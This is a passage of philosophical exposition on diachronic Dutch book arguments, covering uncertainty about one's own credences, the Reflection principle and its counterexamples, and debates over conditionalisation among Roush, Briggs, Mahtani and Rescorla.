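An agent that follows Gallow's rule can still lose money on tickets about its own responses. If such losses are a sign of irrationality, the Dutch book argument requires an agent to know exactly what its credences are, as well as to conditionalise. A closely related Dutch book requires it to trust whatever credences it will have later. Both requirements look implausible, and some philosophers have concluded that all Dutch books with bets at different times are flawed, including the one for conditionalisation.

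### Uncertainty about present credences

In an example from Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only credence 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A bookmaker with a list of Charlotte's credences pays her 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if her credence about London is 0.75. Charlotte has to pay out the £1, so she loses 20p. The bookmaker could tell from the list alone that Charlotte would sell at this price and that the ticket would pay.

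Soshichi Uchii published an argument of this kind in 1973. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, divides the argument's conclusion into two conditions. The first, Confidence, is that an agent is always certain what its credences are. The second, Accuracy, is that an agent is never certain that it has a credence it doesn't have. Charlotte violates Confidence. An agent that violates Accuracy will pay £1 for a worthless ticket.

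Roush argues that neither violation leads to a sure loss. Suppose a coin has landed tails under a cup, and someone with credence 1/2 in heads pays 50p for a £1 ticket on heads. A bookmaker who had peeked would be certain of a profit, but the buyer has not reasoned badly, because as far as they know the coin might have landed heads. Charlotte's credence about London is also a contingent fact she doesn't know. To test whether she is bound to lose, Roush would hold fixed only the credence that sets the ticket's price, Charlotte's 0.8, and let the credence that the ticket is about vary, like the coin. If that credence were anything other than 0.75, Charlotte would keep her 80p.

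This kind of ignorance is easy to understand if credences are dispositions to act, as Ramsey thought. An employer may sincerely deny any racial bias but keep preferring applicants of one race to others with equally good CVs. The employer is wrong about their own disposition and therefore, on Ramsey's view, about their own belief. Pratt-Hartmann's definition allows the same mistake, since an agent may be wrong about what price it would consider fair.

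A less direct argument for Accuracy uses Self-Respect, the principle that an agent's credence in H, given that its present credence in H is x, should be x. Sobel defended this principle with a Dutch book in 1987. Suppose Charlotte would charge 75p for a ticket that pays £1 if London is a capital, conditional on her credence that it is being 0.9. The bookmaker buys that ticket and, if her credence is in fact 0.9, sells her an ordinary ticket for 90p. A side bet covers the case where it isn't. Roush replies that Charlotte is safe if she treats her having a certain credence as irrelevant to whether London is a capital. Her conditional price then always equals her ordinary price. If her credence had been 0.9, she would have charged 90p for the conditional ticket too and lost nothing on the two trades.

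None of this affects the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation. In the barometer example, the agent bets on the barometer and the rain, and loses 10p whatever happens. It needs no opinion about its own prices, because it only has to trade at them. Roush notes that people normally conditionalise without any beliefs about their beliefs.

The bookmaker also profits from Gallow's agent through better information, as she would in the coin case by peeking under the cup. To know which ticket about the agent's response to sell, she has to see the agent's resulting credences, which the agent itself can't see. The deceived agent's loss on a ticket about a real hand is harder to dismiss, because the bookmaker can make the same offer in every case. Roush's reply doesn't help with Caie's sentence, "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2", because the agent's credence in it determines both the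 price of the ticket and whether it pays. But if rational agents need not know their credences exactly, an agent considering Caie's sentence can at least obey the probability axioms.

### Distrust of future credences

Van Fraassen defended Reflection in 1984 with a Dutch book built like Lewis and Teller's, using "my future credence in H will be r" as the condition. Mahtani gives the example of Delia, who at the start of an evening has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy, and credence 0.2 that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and have credence 0.9 that they are healthy. Her present credence in this claim, given that her later credence will be 0.9, is still 0.7, so she violates Reflection.

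The bookmaker buys a £1 ticket on "kebabs are healthy" from Delia for 70p, conditional on Delia's credence in that claim being 0.9 at ten. The bookmaker also sells Delia, for 4p, a ticket that pays 20p if her credence at ten is 0.9. If it is, the bookmaker then sells her an ordinary £1 ticket on "kebabs are healthy" for 90p.

| Credence at ten | Kebabs | Conditional ticket | Side ticket | Ticket at ten | Delia's total |
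|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Healthy | −30p | +16p | +10p | −4p |
| 0.9 | Unhealthy | +70p | +16p | −90p | −4p |
| Not 0.9 | Either | lapses | −4p | no sale | −4p |

Delia loses 4p in every row, but she seems to have done nothing wrong. To satisfy Reflection, she would have to treat her own drunkenness as evidence about kebabs. Spohn (2023) explains Reflection's appeal by reading it as advice to treat your later self as an expert. This advice is sensible if your later self has learned more, but people also forget things, get tired and take drugs.

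*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample to Reflection. One is William Talbott's case of ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, so Reflection would require your credence to be 0.1 now, while you are eating it.

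In Frank Arntzenius's Shangri-La example, monks toss a fair coin and take a traveller to the city through the mountains if it lands heads, or by sea if it lands tails. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace the memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. Suppose the coin lands heads. On the mountain path, the traveller is certain of the route. On arrival, the traveller's credence in having come through the mountains will fall to 1/2, because the same memories would be there either way. This traveller has forgotten nothing and had no memories replaced, and the drop in credence seems reasonable. Yet the traveller violates Reflection on the path, by being certain of the route while expecting to lose that certainty, and violates conditionalisation on arrival, when the credence drops.

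Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, amends the principle for such losses of information. On his version, you should believe what you expect you would later believe if you still had all your current evidence. With that evidence, the diner would be certain of the spaghetti. The amendment doesn't help Delia, because she expects to lose her judgement as well as her evidence.

### When conditionalisers satisfy Reflection

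Van Fraassen (1995) argued that conditionalising implies Reflection. If it did, the counterexamples to Reflection would also count against conditionalisation. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, showed that van Fraassen's argument fails. As Briggs explains, the argument confuses the opinions an agent might actually arrive at with the opinions the agent thinks it might arrive at.

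In the barometer case, suppose an agent's credence in rain given that the barometer falls is 0.8, but the agent mistakenly thinks it is 0.9. The agent is certain that it will conditionalise, so it expects to have credence 0.9 in rain if and only if the barometer falls. Its credence in rain given that its later credence will be 0.9 is therefore the same as its credence in rain given a fall, which is 0.8. The agent violates Reflection, even though it will conditionalise correctly at noon.

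Van Fraassen's bookmaker makes money from this agent by selling it a ticket for 5p that pays 10p if its noon credence is 0.9. The ticket never pays, because the agent's noon credence will never be 0.9. She makes no use of the other two bets, so her whole profit comes from the agent's mistake about its own credences. Anyone who accepts Roush's reply therefore has no reason to blame the agent for the loss.

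Weisberg also proved that Reflection does follow if the agent knows its present conditional credences, is certain that it will conditionalise, and is certain that it will know its later credences. The proof also assumes that the possible evidence forms a partition. But if the agent is certain to learn only truths, self-knowledge is enough to produce a partition. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the propositions that the agent might learn, and let qᵢ be the credences it would have after conditionalising on Eᵢ. Assume that the qᵢ are all different, and let Cᵢ be the proposition that the agent's later credences are qᵢ. Exactly one Cᵢ will be true.

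1. The agent will know its later credences, so qᵢ(Cᵢ) = 1.
2. It gets qᵢ by conditionalising on Eᵢ, so p(Cᵢ|Eᵢ) = 1.
3. It has the credences qᵢ only if it has learned Eᵢ, and it learns only truths, so p(Eᵢ|Cᵢ) = 1.
4. Apart from possibilities with credence zero, Eᵢ and Cᵢ are therefore true in the same cases. Since the Cᵢ form a partition, so do the Eᵢ.

It follows that p(H|Cᵢ) = p(H|Eᵢ) = qᵢ(H), as Reflection requires. Line 3 relies on the agent knowing its present conditional credences, because otherwise the agent could not tell which later credences go with which evidence.

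The agent in the hand example can't satisfy these assumptions, because knowing its own credences would reveal the deception. So anyone who thinks ideal conditionalisers can be unsure what they have learned must also allow them to be unsure of their own credences.

Huttegger connects Reflection to learning without assuming that the agent has any beliefs about its future credences. Imagine an agent whose credences change from a prior p to one of several posteriors p₁, …, pₙ, perhaps after a glimpse whose content it can't put into words. We can ask whether some richer set of propositions, possibly beyond the agent's grasp, would allow us to describe each change as conditioning on a member of a partition. Extending a theorem that Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell published in 1982, Huttegger proves that this is possible if and only if there are weights B₁, …, Bₙ, none negative and together equal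 to 1, such that for every possibility w

p(w) = B₁p₁(w) + … + Bₙpₙ(w).

We construct the richer space by splitting every possibility w into n copies and giving the i-th copy the probability Bᵢpᵢ(w). The probabilities of the copies of w then add up to p(w), and conditioning on "the i-th copy is actual" gives pᵢ. For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that a vase is green, and a dim glimpse will change this to 0.9 or 0.1. Equal weights give the following probabilities.

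| | Glimpse of the first kind | Glimpse of the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Not green | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Conditioning on the first column gives 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, even if the agent has no words for the difference between the glimpses. Huttegger compares this to a machine that Skyrms described. To its engineer, the machine's probabilities appear to shift without any evidence the engineer could state, but the machine conditionalises at the level of its machine language.

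In the spaghetti example, a credence of 1 is certain to become 0.1. This fails the theorem's condition, because the earlier credence is not an average of the possible later ones. Roughly, Huttegger takes such a failure to show that the change is not a response to learning and is therefore irrational.

An agent can meet the condition and still be open to a Dutch book. The agent in the hand example meets it only with a weight of zero on the credences it will have if the hand is real, even though it has credence 0.6 that it will have them. The theorem does not link the weights to the agent's expectations. If the agent is certain to know which posterior it has, which Huttegger calls luminosity, then each weight must equal the agent's credence that it will have that posterior, and van Fraassen's Reflection follows.

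### Telling the two books apart

Christensen takes the Dutch book against agents who violate Reflection as a reason to distrust every Dutch book that involves bets at different times. Suppose two friends have credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in rain. If a bookmaker sells the first a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and buys the same kind of ticket from the second, the friends together lose 20p, but their disagreement makes neither of them irrational. Christensen thinks that one person's earlier and later credences can also differ without irrationality. If he is right, the Dutch book for conditionalisation fails as an argument, even though its arithmetic is correct.

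Briggs replies that people could not plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later beliefs were as unrelated as two strangers' beliefs. Some requirement of coherence over time must therefore hold, but it must let people change their minds. Briggs looks for it by separating incoherence from self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are, or will be, incoherent. The bets an agent actually makes reveal incoherence only if those same bets would lose money in every possible world, including worlds where the agent's credences are different.

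Suppose Delia stays sober and buys no ticket at ten. In a world where her credence at ten is 0.9 and kebabs are unhealthy, the two bets she did make would win her 16p and 70p, so they reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence. The agent with the barometer loses 10p in every world Briggs considers, so the book for conditionalisation passes the test. But it passes only because Briggs assumes that the agent can't mistake its evidence, and so considers only worlds where that evidence is true.

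Briggs advises Delia to correct her future opinions for expected error rather than ignore them. Given that an agent's later credence in H will be r, its present credence in H should be r minus the amount by which it expects r to exceed what its evidence will support. This rule, called Distorted Reflection, follows from the probability axioms. Delia expects an excess of 0.2, so given a later credence of 0.9, her present credence should be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In another of Briggs's examples, adapted from Maher, you are 90% certain that your friend Persi knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and you will be certain of whatever he tells you. Given that you will become certain of heads, your present credence in heads should be 0.95, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guesses correctly.

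Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) that some reasonable self-doubt is still incoherent by Briggs's test. Suppose Delia will know at ten, drunk or sober, whether her credence is 0.9. That fact is then part of her evidence, so the test covers only worlds where it is true, and she loses 4p in all of them. She is therefore incoherent by Briggs's standard, though she has as much reason as before to distrust her drunken judgement. Mahtani concludes that the test doesn't let us accept the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation while rejecting the one for Reflection, and that we should reject both.

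Something is wrong with this version of Delia, but not with her credences at the start of the evening. At ten she learns that her credence is 0.9. If she conditionalised on this, her credence would return to 0.7, which would make what she had learned false. The bookmaker is therefore exploiting a later failure to conditionalise, which the sober Delia only predicts.

In her later paper, Mahtani proposes a different test, modelled on logical consistency. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. On her test, an agent is incoherent if it would accept bets that lose money however we interpret the non-logical words in them. The bookmaker must be able to plan the book from a list of the agent's credences in sentences, without understanding what the sentences are about.

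Charlotte passes this test. If "credence" meant half of what it actually means, the sentence "Charlotte's credence is 0.75" would be false, and she would gain 80p. Delia passes for the same reason. Suppose she becomes drunk and we interpret "my credence at ten is 0.9" as something false. The conditional ticket then lapses, but she still buys the ticket at ten, and she gains 6p if "kebabs are healthy" is true under the same interpretation.

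Mahtani compares Delia with Fred, a student with credence 0.2 that his experiment will have a positive result. His conditional credence in his hypothesis given a positive result is 0.7, but if he gets one, he will become overexcited and have credence 0.9. The bookmaker uses the same three bets, with the positive result as the condition, and Fred loses 4p. Mahtani maintains that Fred loses under every interpretation.

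That isn't quite right for the book as she describes it. Suppose Fred becomes certain of the sentence "the result is positive" and we interpret it as something false. The conditional ticket lapses but the later ticket doesn't, so Fred can gain 6p, just as Delia did. Rescorla's repair prevents this by making the later ticket conditional too, so that both tickets lapse under the same interpretations. The same repair works against Delia only if she knows her credence at ten, since otherwise she may not think 90p a fair price for a ticket conditional on that credence being 0.9.

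Because agents can forget things, Mahtani leaves open whether the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation succeeds. Her bookmaker must know in advance what credences the agent will have after learning E. If this means the credences the agent will have whenever E is all it has learned, the argument implies that people are incoherent if they forget what they ate for dinner last year. If it means the credences the agent will have when it has learned E and forgotten nothing, the argument supports a weaker rule that forgetful people can follow. Mahtani doesn't decide which information is relevant to coherence.

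Rescorla agrees with Mahtani about Reflection but rejects her test. He argues that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences, so the result of a bet on some other proposition is irrelevant. He thinks the flaw in van Fraassen's book is the sale at ten, for which the bookmaker must know whether Delia's credence is 0.9. Suppose it is, but the bookmaker and Delia both believe it isn't. The bookmaker then makes no offer, and if kebabs are unhealthy, Delia ends the evening 86p richer. Rescorla holds that Delia could make this mistake because people can be wrong about their credences as they can about anything else. For example, a defence lawyer who is fairly sure of his client's guilt may convince himself that he doubts it.

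The Dutch book for conditionalisation still works despite this objection, because Rescorla's version allows for false certainties. His converse theorem also shows that conditionalisers who violate Reflection cannot be Dutch booked, provided that they obey the probability axioms. Suppose Delia becomes certain that her credence is 0.9 and conditionalises on this. Her credence is then 0.7, so she is wrong about it, but she turns down the ticket for 90p and van Fraassen's Dutch book fails. Rescorla claims only that the argument for conditionalisation, if it succeeds, does not commit us to Reflection.

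Rescorla's repair also works when the condition is a statement of total knowledge, TKψ, as long as the possible statements form a partition. The noon ticket is then conditional on TKψ, and the book succeeds even if the agent is wrong about which statement is true. The agent must be able to become certain of such a statement, but it does not have to know its own credences.

Rescorla grants that there may be a sound Dutch book argument for Reflection that applies to agents who know their own credences perfectly and cannot be wrong about them. This doesn't trouble him, because no human being is like that. Weisberg's result implies that if an agent has such complete self-knowledge and its possible evidence forms a partition, it can violate Reflection only if it is not certain that it will conditionalise.
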